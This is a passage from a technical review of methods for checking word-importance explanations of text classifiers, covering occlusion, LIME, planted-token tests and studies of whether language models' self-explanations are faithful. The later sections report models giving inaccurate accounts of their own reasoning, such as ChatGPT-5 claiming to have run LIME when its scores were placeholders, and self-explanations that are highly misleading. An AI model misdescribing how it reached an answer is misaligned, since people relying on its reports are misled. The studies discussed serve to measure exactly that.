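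The tests used three labeling rules. In the simplest, "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In the token-in-context rule, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both "#0" and "#1" occur, and whichever comes first determines the label. The data for the two-token rules also included some ordinary texts with a single special token inserted and their labels unchanged, so that the classifier would not treat every text with a special token as artificial.

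The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that a map ranks first (for the single-token rule) or in its top two. The table gives precision averaged over film-review sentences, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments. LIME used 3,000 altered copies per text, and Integrated Gradients used the baseline input that worked best for each classifier.

| Classifier | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
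|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

LIME almost always found a single planted token and usually found about three quarters of the tokens in a two-token rule. A random ranking averaged 0.06 or less. LIME did about equally well on both architectures, but the length of the gradient vector was the best measure for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on two-token rules. Each result comes from one trained classifier and one run, so small differences mean little.

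LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For BERT, it averaged 0.83 over all nine combinations of dataset and rule when LIME replaced missing words with the unknown-word token, 0.78 with the mask token and 0.76 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because the classifier had seen that token, but not the mask token, during training on the task. Sampling too few copies also lowered precision, which for the single-token rule on Wikipedia comments was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000.

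Some of LIME's misses may not be mistakes. On film-review sentences with the token-in-context rule, its precision for BERT was 0.88, and the lower-ranked of the rule's two tokens was in seventh place on average. That precision means at most 24% of the texts had a token outside the top two, so the missing token in those texts must have ranked about 23rd on average. The sentences average about 20 tokens, so LIME put it at or near the bottom, probably with a negative score. The classifier may have learned that the context token points to one class unless the other class's token is also present. A negative score would then be accurate, but the test counts it as a miss. Gradient length avoids this problem because it has no sign.

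### How occlusion would do on planted rules

Bastings and colleagues did not test occlusion, but we can work out how it would score an idealised classifier. Suppose we add "#1" and the context token to "superb brilliant tight film", and the classifier then returns 0.99 whatever the other words are. Deleting either planted token returns the score to its original 0.9, so each gets an occlusion score of 0.09. Occlusion passes the test because the other words all get zero.

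Occlusion passes because both two-token rules require both tokens. It would fail on a rule that either of two planted tokens could satisfy, as it does with "superb" and "brilliant". None of the three rules works like this, so a high score on them would not show that occlusion can handle redundant words. A fair test of the two baselines would include both kinds of rule.

The drop of 0.09 is also small, because the planted label agrees with the phrase's own sentiment. In a real network, the other words would have scores slightly above or below zero, and one of them might outrank the planted tokens. With "#0" instead of "#1", deleting a planted token would lower the negative class's score by 0.89. Bastings and colleagues repeated their test with planted labels that always contradicted the original ones and got very similar results, but again they did not test occlusion.

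### Why success may not carry over

A planted token has a single meaning and almost completely determines the label. Ordinary words usually provide weaker evidence, and their effects depend on one another. A method can find the planted tokens and still rank the remaining words incorrectly, which the test does not check. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, at least once we have ruled out a negative score, because a method that misses such an obvious rule is unlikely to find a subtle one.

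The test also uses a classifier that we trained for the purpose. A researcher studying a commercial service usually cannot plant a rule in its classifier, and has to assume that a method behaves similarly on both classifiers. The table gives little support for that assumption, since the gradient methods performed very differently on BERT and the LSTM.

An unknown shortcut is harder to find because the developer doesn't know how many tokens to look for. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which uses LIME as one of several shortcut detectors, warns that a detector can rank nearly all shortcuts above the other words but score them only very slightly higher. The detector's accuracy then depends heavily on the threshold.

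### Joining texts of different classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by joining existing texts into a "mosaic". Half of the texts in a mosaic belong to a target class and the rest to other classes. A good map for the target class should give positive scores to words in the target-class texts and negative scores to words in the others.

To keep long texts from dominating, they divide each text's scores by its number of tokens. The TextFocus score is then:

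(positive scores in target texts + negative scores in other texts) / all scores

Every term here must be an absolute value. The paper's formula keeps the minus signs, so positive and negative scores could cancel out. Suppose a mosaic joins "superb brilliant tight film" with "dull slow film", and the target class is positive. A map gives the first four words 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the other three −0.4, −0.2 and 0.15. The correct part is 0.7/4 + 0.6/3 = 0.375, the incorrect part is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the score is 0.375/0.425, or 0.88.

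The score would be the same if the map gave the entire 0.7 to the first "film". TextFocus measures only whether the credit falls in the right text, so it cannot show whether "superb" or "tight" matters more. Occlusion and LIME disagree on questions of this kind.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers, again without occlusion. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.918 on film-review sentences, 0.830 on IMDB reviews and 0.943 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 respectively on the same datasets. The other four methods scored close to 0.5, about what a random map would get. As a check, they applied Integrated Gradients to an untrained classifier, and the method's average on film-review sentences fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

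The study's version of LIME weights altered copies by their similarity in the model's own embedding and fits the surrogate with lasso, so the results may not hold for the standard package. The test is also unsuitable for maps that don't distinguish positive from negative evidence. Gradient length, which did very well on planted rules in BERT, would score about 0.5 here because all its scores are positive and about half of them fall in the wrong texts.

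TextFocus assumes that each text contains evidence only for its own label. A favourable review that criticises the acting breaks this assumption, and a map that correctly gives the criticism a negative score loses points. Mariotti and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which reduces the problem without eliminating it.

A mosaic is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on single texts. When a mosaic repeated one sentence several times, the word rankings in the copies had a rank-biased overlap of about 0.9, so position had little effect. But the classifier may still treat a mixture of opposite opinions differently from an ordinary review.

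Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) ran an earlier test, in *Evaluating neural explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, that also combined texts of different classes and checked whether the top-ranked word came from the right part. They also compared maps with human annotations. For one gradient method applied to an LSTM on newsgroup messages, the top word came from the right part 25% of the time, but matched a word that people had marked only 7% of the time. Some drop is to be expected, because there are fewer marked words than words in the right part.

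### Comparing a trained classifier with an untrained one

Sometimes we know only that two maps should differ. If a map reflects what a classifier has learned, it should change when we replace the learned weights with random ones. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* applies this test to KernelSHAP and three gradient methods by randomising the layers on top of a pretrained language model.

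For KernelSHAP, the top quarters of tokens overlapped by an average of 0.65 when both classifiers were trained, and by 0.29 when one was untrained. For plain gradients, the overlap was 0.68 when both were trained and 0.69 when one was untrained, so these maps depended very little on whether the top layers had been trained. Two random quarters of the tokens would overlap by about 0.14. Some overlap above that level is reasonable, because the trained and untrained classifiers share the same underlying language model.

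A second version of the test is less convincing. The study replaced tokens in ranked order until the prediction changed. Even on an untrained classifier, every method needed fewer replacements than a random ranking, which the study treats as a failure. But an untrained classifier still computes a score from the text, and some words affect that score more than others. A map that finds those words is faithful to the classifier, and occlusion would presumably find them too. The result is more useful as a warning about deletion metrics, since a map can do better than random even when the classifier has learned nothing about the task. The study sensibly recommends reporting the metric for an untrained classifier as a baseline.

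*More Than Words* (2021) repeated the overlap test with whole sentences. In 10 of 12 cases, the top sentences of the trained and untrained classifiers overlapped less than the top tokens did. The lower overlap may not reflect an advantage for sentences, because a review has few of them and two unrelated selections will often have none in common.

Neither study tested occlusion or LIME. Pham and colleagues' randomised classifiers, described earlier, provide some evidence for occlusion, since most of its scores changed sign. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A map of random numbers would pass it, but would not agree across two trained classifiers.

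### Matching the words that people marked

Human rationales are words that people mark as evidence for a label. Researchers often score explanations against them, although they come from annotators, not the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of word-importance methods, notes that methods that score well on deletion metrics often miss the words people marked. It adds that planted shortcuts provide a ground truth about the model that human rationales alone cannot.

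Mihaila and colleagues used human rationales to evaluate LIME-LLM, their version of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps. They chose 50 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), toxic posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a map scores a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance.

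| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34%, 87% and 135% on three datasets. These percentages are misleading because LIME scored at chance on the first dataset and far below chance on the other two. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on the toxic posts, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

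They attribute LIME's poor results to broken text that gives the classifier no useful signal. But a map without any signal should score about 0.5, so 0.255 suggests a systematic reversal. The test may have used the LIME package's default setting, which explains class 1. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test included no texts from either class. In SST-2 it is the positive class, which is right for half the texts. Explaining class 1 for every text would therefore produce scores below chance on CoLA and HateXplain and close to chance on SST-2, as in the table. This is only a guess, but it needs checking before anyone cites the gains as evidence against LIME.

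LIME-LLM's lead over the other methods is much smaller. On film reviews, it beat Integrated Gradients by 0.016 on 50 texts. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.578, well below Integrated Gradients. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, SHAP also beat LIME-LLM on film reviews, 0.455 to 0.425.

Even a large and reliable gain would show only greater plausibility, since the answer key contains no information about the classifier. To create rationales for tuning LIME-LLM's prompts, Mihaila and colleagues asked a language model to label texts and highlight the important words. On small validation sets, its highlights matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.66 for film reviews and 0.88 for ungrammatical sentences. The language model had no access to the classifier, so its highlights could not have explained the classifier's predictions. LIME-LLM does query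 the classifier, but its language model also helps choose which words to replace, which alone could raise its agreement with people.

Restricting the test to texts that the classifier labels correctly does not solve the problem either, because a classifier can be right for the wrong reason, as the newsgroup classifier was when it relied on the word "Posting".

### Human agreement for occlusion and LIME

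Atanasova and colleagues compared the two baselines directly. They measured each map's agreement with the words people marked, using average precision. For each marked word, they calculated the share of words up to its position in the map's ranking that people had marked, then averaged these shares. If people marked two words and a map ranks them first and third, its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The table shows the mean over all texts and five trained classifiers.

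| Architecture | Dataset | LIME | Occlusion | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | e-SNLI | 0.465 | 0.537 | 0.297 |
| Transformer | Film reviews | 0.127 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Transformer | Tweets | 0.745 | 0.710 | 0.573 |
| CNN | e-SNLI | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| CNN | Tweets | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.573 |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 0.429 | 0.358 | 0.297 |
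| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.638 | 0.694 | 0.573 |

LIME is ahead in five rows and occlusion in four, and both always beat a random ranking. The scores are not comparable across datasets because people marked about half the words in the tweets but only about 7% in the film reviews. Even a random ranking therefore does well on tweets.

For the transformer on e-SNLI, LIME did better than occlusion in the previous section's masking test, but occlusion agrees better with people. On film reviews, both methods agree with people more than a random ranking does, although they mostly did worse than random under masking. Atanasova and colleagues likewise found that high faithfulness did not necessarily go with high human agreement, and they warn against treating the two as the same property.

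They also ran both methods on untrained classifiers. For the transformer on e-SNLI, agreement with people fell to 0.264 for LIME and 0.292 for occlusion, slightly below the random ranking, so the maps do depend on what the classifier learned. On film reviews, however, occlusion scored 0.084 without training and 0.091 with it, so training barely changed how well its maps agreed with people.

Human rationales are still useful when a map is meant to help people find evidence, for example when a moderator has to review a flagged post quickly. They can also help find faults in a classifier. If a map has passed other tests of faithfulness but gives most of its weight to words that no annotator marked, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, and a developer can test this by editing those words.

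## Using the two baselines to judge a language model's own explanations

A language model can classify a review and then explain its own answer, for example by listing the words that influenced the answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-explanations with occlusion and LIME maps of the same predictions. Their study is a useful example, partly because the problems with its measurements are instructive.

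The study used 100 random sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each one, ChatGPT had to give a label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score for every word and punctuation mark, from −1 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and everything else 0.

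### A separate classifier for each prompt

ChatGPT scored the words before giving its label in one version of the experiment and after giving it in the other. A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so the word scores can influence the label only when they come first. The request for scores is in the prompt in both versions, however, and could affect the label even when the scores come second.

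ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked for no explanation, 88% when it gave its prediction before the explanation, and 85% when it gave the explanation first. When the prompt asked for only a few important words instead of a full set of scores, accuracy fell to 83% with the prediction first and 80% with the explanation first. Huang and colleagues suspect that scoring words one by one is a poor way to reason about sentiment. The three-sentence gap between the two orders is weak evidence that order affects accuracy, but the fall from 92% to 80% is stronger evidence that asking for an explanation lowers it.

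The prompt is part of the classifier, and these figures show that changing it changes some of the labels. Huang and colleagues therefore computed separate occlusion and LIME maps for each order and ran the deletion tests with the matching prompt. The self-explanations from the two orders are not comparable because they explain different classifiers.

They could not follow this rule for the short lists of important words, because asking for a list requires a different prompt. They instead treated each list as if an outside explainer had written it about the original classifier.

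### No clear winner

The table shows the results on the five deletion metrics described earlier.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Top-word flip rate (higher is better) | Words deleted before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% | 0.00 |
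| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% | −0.02 |
| Explanation first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% | −0.03 |
| Prediction first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Prediction first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% | 0.02 |
| Prediction first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% | −0.01 |

No method is best on every metric. When ChatGPT predicts before explaining, LIME is best or tied for best on every metric except the top-word flip rate, where occlusion leads because of how the metric works. ChatGPT's own explanations do about as well as LIME's on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the share of words deleted before a flip.

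The short lists did no better overall. Deleting the words ChatGPT listed lowered the score by 0.10 when the explanation came first and 0.11 when the prediction came first. Deleting the same number of words chosen by LIME lowered it by 0.17 and 0.18. Keeping only ChatGPT's words preserved the score slightly better than keeping only LIME's. The prompt may have made the lists worse, because it asked for words ranked from most to least positive, which is poorly suited to explaining a negative label.

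The methods had similar faithfulness scores, but every pair of maps differed strongly in which words they marked as important. Krishna and colleagues had also found strong disagreement between methods, but Huang and colleagues point out that explanations of ordinary classifiers usually also differ much more in faithfulness than these did.

The clearest difference between ChatGPT's self-explanations and LIME is how much computation they need. LIME's default of 5,000 queries per sentence was impractical, so the study used ten queries per token, or 183 per sentence on average. Even this took about 20 minutes per sentence, and the default would have taken about nine hours at the same speed. The study concludes that self-explanations could replace LIME and require less computation. But LIME's sampling noise is about five times as large with 183 samples as with 5,000, so ChatGPT matched a rather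 noisy version of LIME.

### Rounded confidence and tied scores

The main problem was that Huang and colleagues used the confidence ChatGPT wrote in its answer as the classifier's output, because ChatGPT's service did not return token probabilities at the time. ChatGPT usually wrote a round number such as 0.8 or 0.9, and often repeated the same number after a word was removed. As a result, the occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT gave its explanation first and for 54.5% when it gave its prediction first.

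Rounding can hide real effects. Suppose a four-word text scores 0.90, each word contributes 0.03, and the model rounds its scores to one decimal place. Deleting one word lowers the score to 0.87, which rounds to 0.9, so occlusion gives every word zero. Deleting two words lowers it to 0.84, which rounds to 0.8. LIME detects this drop because some of its copies are missing more than one word. With unlimited samples at the default bandwidth, it would give each word 0.07, more than twice the true effect.

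Some of the insensitivity may be real. In one example, ChatGPT scored "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" at 0.90. After "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were deleted, the remaining "One of the, movies" still scored 0.80. Deleting "One" then lowered the score to 0.50. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model infers the missing words or treats the gaps as typing errors, and "One of the … movies" does sound like the beginning of praise.

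ChatGPT's word scores were coarse too. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but had only 2.72 different scores on average when ChatGPT gave its explanation before its prediction, and 5.69 when it gave the prediction first. Adding examples with finer scores to the prompt did not help much. ChatGPT's scores became less rounded, but it still used few distinct values and tended to copy the example's score for a word like "the" into new sentences. This looks more like imitating the examples than explaining its own prediction.

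Ties also exaggerate disagreement between maps. If software breaks ties at random, a map's expected rank agreement with itself, over all the tokens, is the number of distinct scores divided by the number of tokens. ChatGPT's map of "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" has three distinct scores for nine tokens, so its expected agreement with itself is only one third. The averages above give an expected self-agreement of roughly 0.15 with the explanation first and 0.31 with the prediction first. Low rank agreement between ChatGPT and a baseline is hard to interpret because identical maps could score this low.

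The damage is most obvious in the deletion rank correlation, which should be 1 for occlusion by definition but is 0.00 and −0.02 in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random tie-breaking among the many equal values, but ties can explain only part of it. In an 18-word sentence where 15 words have no effect and the other three have different effects, random tie-breaking would lower the expected correlation to 0.42. If ten words had no effect and the other eight had different effects, which is closer to the prediction-first results, it would be 0.83. An uneven spread of zeros across sentences could lower the average, but hardly to zero. ChatGPT may also have answered repeated queries differently, or there may be a mistake in the calculation.

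Misreading the confidence scores is another possible source of error. The prompt asks for confidence in the chosen label, and ChatGPT gave one negative sentence the label 0 with a confidence of 0.7, which is a score of 0.3 for the positive class. Without this conversion, an edit that changed the answer from positive at 0.7 to negative at 0.7 would seem to have no effect. The paper says it used the stated number as the model's prediction, but it also lists a "hideous, confusing spectacle" at 0.00, which makes sense only as a score for the positive class.

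The signs of the word scores are just as uncertain. When ChatGPT gave its prediction first, it labelled a sentence about Japanese animation as negative and gave "challenge" a score of 0.4. The prompt defines a positive score as support for positive sentiment, but ChatGPT probably meant that the word was important to the negative label. Anyone ranking the words has to choose between these readings, and the wrong choice would rank the strongest evidence for the label last.

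### Two readings of the result

Huang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the maps differ so much but have similar faithfulness scores. The metrics may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may be mediocre and a much better ranking may exist.

Strong evidence supports the first explanation. The coarse scores clearly impaired the single-word metrics, and the sample is small. If the difference between two methods' comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences, the average over 100 sentences would have a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as ChatGPT's lead over LIME when the explanation came first.

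The study also has no random ranking, so we don't know whether any of the three methods did better than chance. ChatGPT's best comprehensiveness of 0.27 is much closer to the 0.218 of Zhou and Shah's random rankings than to the 0.682 that LIME reached on their RoBERTa classifier. Raw scores from different classifiers are not comparable, but ChatGPT's low score is a good reason to include a random ranking.

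We can test the second explanation by searching for a better ranking, as Zhou and Shah did. A search that keeps one partial ranking at a time would take about 340 queries for an 18-word sentence, less than twice as many as Huang and colleagues used for LIME. If the search found a ranking with a comprehensiveness of 0.6, the three methods Huang and colleagues tested would indeed be mediocre. If the best score stayed near 0.3 even when the search kept more partial rankings at a time, there would be little room for any method to stand out.

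A third possibility is that several rankings are equally faithful. In "superb brilliant tight film", swapping "superb" and "brilliant" at the top of LIME's ranking leaves comprehensiveness at 0.575, but the two rankings have a rank agreement of 0 for the top two words. Reviews often contain more than one word of praise, so some disagreement between equally faithful rankings is expected.

Huang and colleagues see the coarse predictions as a limitation of current interpretability methods rather than of the model, because a person couldn't give a precise number for the effect of one missing word either. This argument applies to the confidence the model writes down, but a language model also computes a probability for each possible next token, and that probability can change even when the written confidence doesn't.

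### What a better comparison would need

Several changes would make the experiment much more informative:

1. Use token probabilities if the service returns them. With labels 1 and 0, the positive score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0". If only labels are available, send each text many times and use the share of positive answers.
2. Ask for the label first and request the explanation in a follow-up message. The label then cannot depend on the request, and one set of occlusion and LIME maps can serve as the baseline for any number of explanation prompts.
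3. Use more texts. Under the assumption above, a difference of 0.02 would need about 400 texts to reach two standard errors.
4. Repeat the LIME runs with different random seeds and repeat the self-explanations too, including with reworded requests.
5. Score a random ranking and, if the budget allows, a searched ranking.
6. State how the metrics treat ties, and use average ranks for rank correlations.

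The second change also reduces computation, since each baseline query has to produce only a label. Even with everything in one prompt, the model can stop after the label and confidence if the prompt asks for the prediction first, whereas asking for the explanation first makes it score every word in every query.

To help interpret a good result, we could add a control by asking a different language model, which has not seen the classifier's answers, to list the important words in each text. If its lists do as well as the classifier's, the self-explanations may still be faithful, but they are not evidence that the classifier has special knowledge of its own predictions.

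### Comparing self-explanations with people and gradients

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, suggest that the unclear result for ChatGPT may come from the small sample, and that language models are not designed to produce numerical word scores. They instead asked three open models, two versions of Gemma and one of Llama 3, to label each text and then, in a follow-up message, to quote the most important phrases. The models labelled 200 short extracts from film reviews and sorted 200 titles of food recalls by type of hazard.

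They compared the phrases the models quoted with phrases that people had marked and with three maps based on gradients or attention. On the food recalls, the models' phrases correlated with the human ones and with gradient × input. On the film reviews, they correlated with the human phrases to varying degrees but with none of the three maps. The difference may come from the tasks, because a recall title usually has one or two decisive words, such as "salmonella", while the evidence in a review is more spread out.

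In masking tests, the human annotators' phrases were about as faithful as the models' own. Because the annotators knew nothing about the models, Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate what a person would say. Such imitation works when the model relies on the same words as people, but it would fail for a classifier like the one that used "Posting" to recognise atheism.

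The masking results also depend on how each model handles an empty text. Gemma-2B labelled every fully masked food recall "biological", so a recall it had originally labelled "biological" could keep that label even after losing every word. Llama 3 reported that the text was missing for 83% of the fully masked recalls but only 19% of the fully masked reviews. These differences make it risky to compare flip rates across models or tasks.

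Randl and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the text that should change the label. The two larger models succeeded on about 95% of the film reviews. On the food recalls, success ranged from 11% to 41%. The Gemma models often just put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", another biological hazard. We can easily check a counterfactual by sending it back to the model. Randl and colleagues recommend counterfactuals as an alternative to LIME and SHAP, but they did not run either method, so we can't tell from their study which is better.

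### Checking whether the model can still answer

Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to guess even when words were missing, whereas Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, allowed the answer "unknown". They asked each model to list the words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine, replaced those words with a placeholder, and had the model classify the result in a new conversation. They counted a list as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. This test doesn't use confidence scores, so rounding doesn't affect it.

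Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and an entailment task, which asks whether one text follows from another. On the reviews, Mistral did best when listing important words, Falcon 40B when masking the words itself, and the Llama 2 models when writing counterfactuals. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful word lists only for the simpler set of reading questions and the entailment task. Rewording the prompts made little difference for that model, so its failures were probably not due to unlucky phrasing. They conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

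It is fair to test whether the model's statement about its own behaviour is true, but their test does not include word lists from occlusion, LIME or random selection. A model that answers "unknown" whenever it sees a few placeholders would pass with almost any list, while one that always guesses would fail even with a perfect list. Long lists also have an advantage, so a comparison with random lists of the same length would show how much the model's choice of words contributes.

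### Later studies

The three studies above used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) also used older open models, the Tulu-2 versions of Llama 2, but it solved the rounding problem by computing occlusion from token probabilities. It compared occlusion's top word with the single word that the model named as most important, using 1,000 texts from the Sentiment140 dataset.

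Masking the word the model chose changed the label in 12.4% of cases for the 7B model and 13.4% for the 13B model, compared with 34.2% and 30.4% for occlusion's top word. With two labels, occlusion's rate is the highest possible on this test, as explained earlier. The models therefore found a word that changed the label in roughly 36% and 44% of the texts where one existed. We would still need the rate for a randomly chosen word to judge how good those results are.

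Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the word that occlusion ranked highest. On new Sentiment140 texts, the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the 7B model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the 13B model. On news articles, however, the 7B model's rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. The gains on this test are not surprising, because the training teaches a model to predict its own occlusion map. More interestingly, models trained on one style of explanation also improved on others, such as editing a text to change its label. The trained models would be a poor choice for an independent comparison with occlusion, because their training answers came from occlusion.

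In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They compared the models' self-explanations with explanations from LEMON, a variant of LIME for record pairs, and CERTA, which copies values from other records and counts how often the answer changes. They ran every experiment five times and found little variation.

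They measured faithfulness by the same area under the F1 curve that Atanasova and colleagues used, where lower is better. LEMON and CERTA scored below 0.1, while self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. The smallest average gap was 0.048, between LEMON and ChatGPT-5 prompted to reason step by step. All the differences were statistically significant. The self-explanations also depended on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's tau between the rankings from two different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5.

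This is stronger evidence than the ChatGPT study provides, but it has some of the same gaps. The study includes no random ranking. It also seems to compare one set of LEMON and CERTA results per model with self-explanations from three prompts, so at least some of the comparisons probably mix prompts. Removing details from two matching records can easily make them look different, so the F1 score might fall quickly under many rankings. LEMON and CERTA also have an advantage because they choose words by changing the input, much as the test does.

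Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and gave the formula, but in several answers it described the numbers as placeholders or the product of a rule of thumb. Claude described its method as inspired by LIME but not the full algorithm. Llama gave different methods for different records. A self-explanation presented as a LIME map therefore can't replace one computed by running LIME.

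One proposal is to use the model's self-explanations to choose which words or fields to test, then run LEMON or CERTA only on those. This was almost as faithful as the full methods and used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. But it may never test an important word that the self-explanation leaves out, and that word could be the kind of shortcut a developer wants to find.

LIME can also help check free-text explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses a LIME-based method to compare the input words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. This method scales to tens of thousands of examples, while an earlier one based on SHAP could handle only about 100. Agreement between the two sets of words is a useful sign of consistency, but an explanation can depend on the right words and still describe their role incorrectly.

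Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that deletion tests are entirely unsuitable for self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, change their output when a comma is missing, and keep predicting a sentiment after all the sentiment words have been removed. The first two problems call for controls, such as repeated queries and harmless edits, to measure how much the output varies anyway. The third is partly evidence about the explanation. If a model's explanation cites certain words as the basis for its answer, but the answer stays the same without them, we have a reason to doubt the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

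In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which doesn't require deleting words. They tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, on 7,000 altered examples from health, business and ethics datasets. Self-explanations improved the predictions by 11% to 37% on their normalised measure, although 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

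They also included explanations written by other models, a control close to the one suggested above. The self-explanations were more useful for prediction, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence against the idea that self-explanations only repeat what a well-informed outsider would say. It does not show that a model can score individual words accurately, because an explanation can give a general rule that helps with prediction and still rank the words of a particular text badly.
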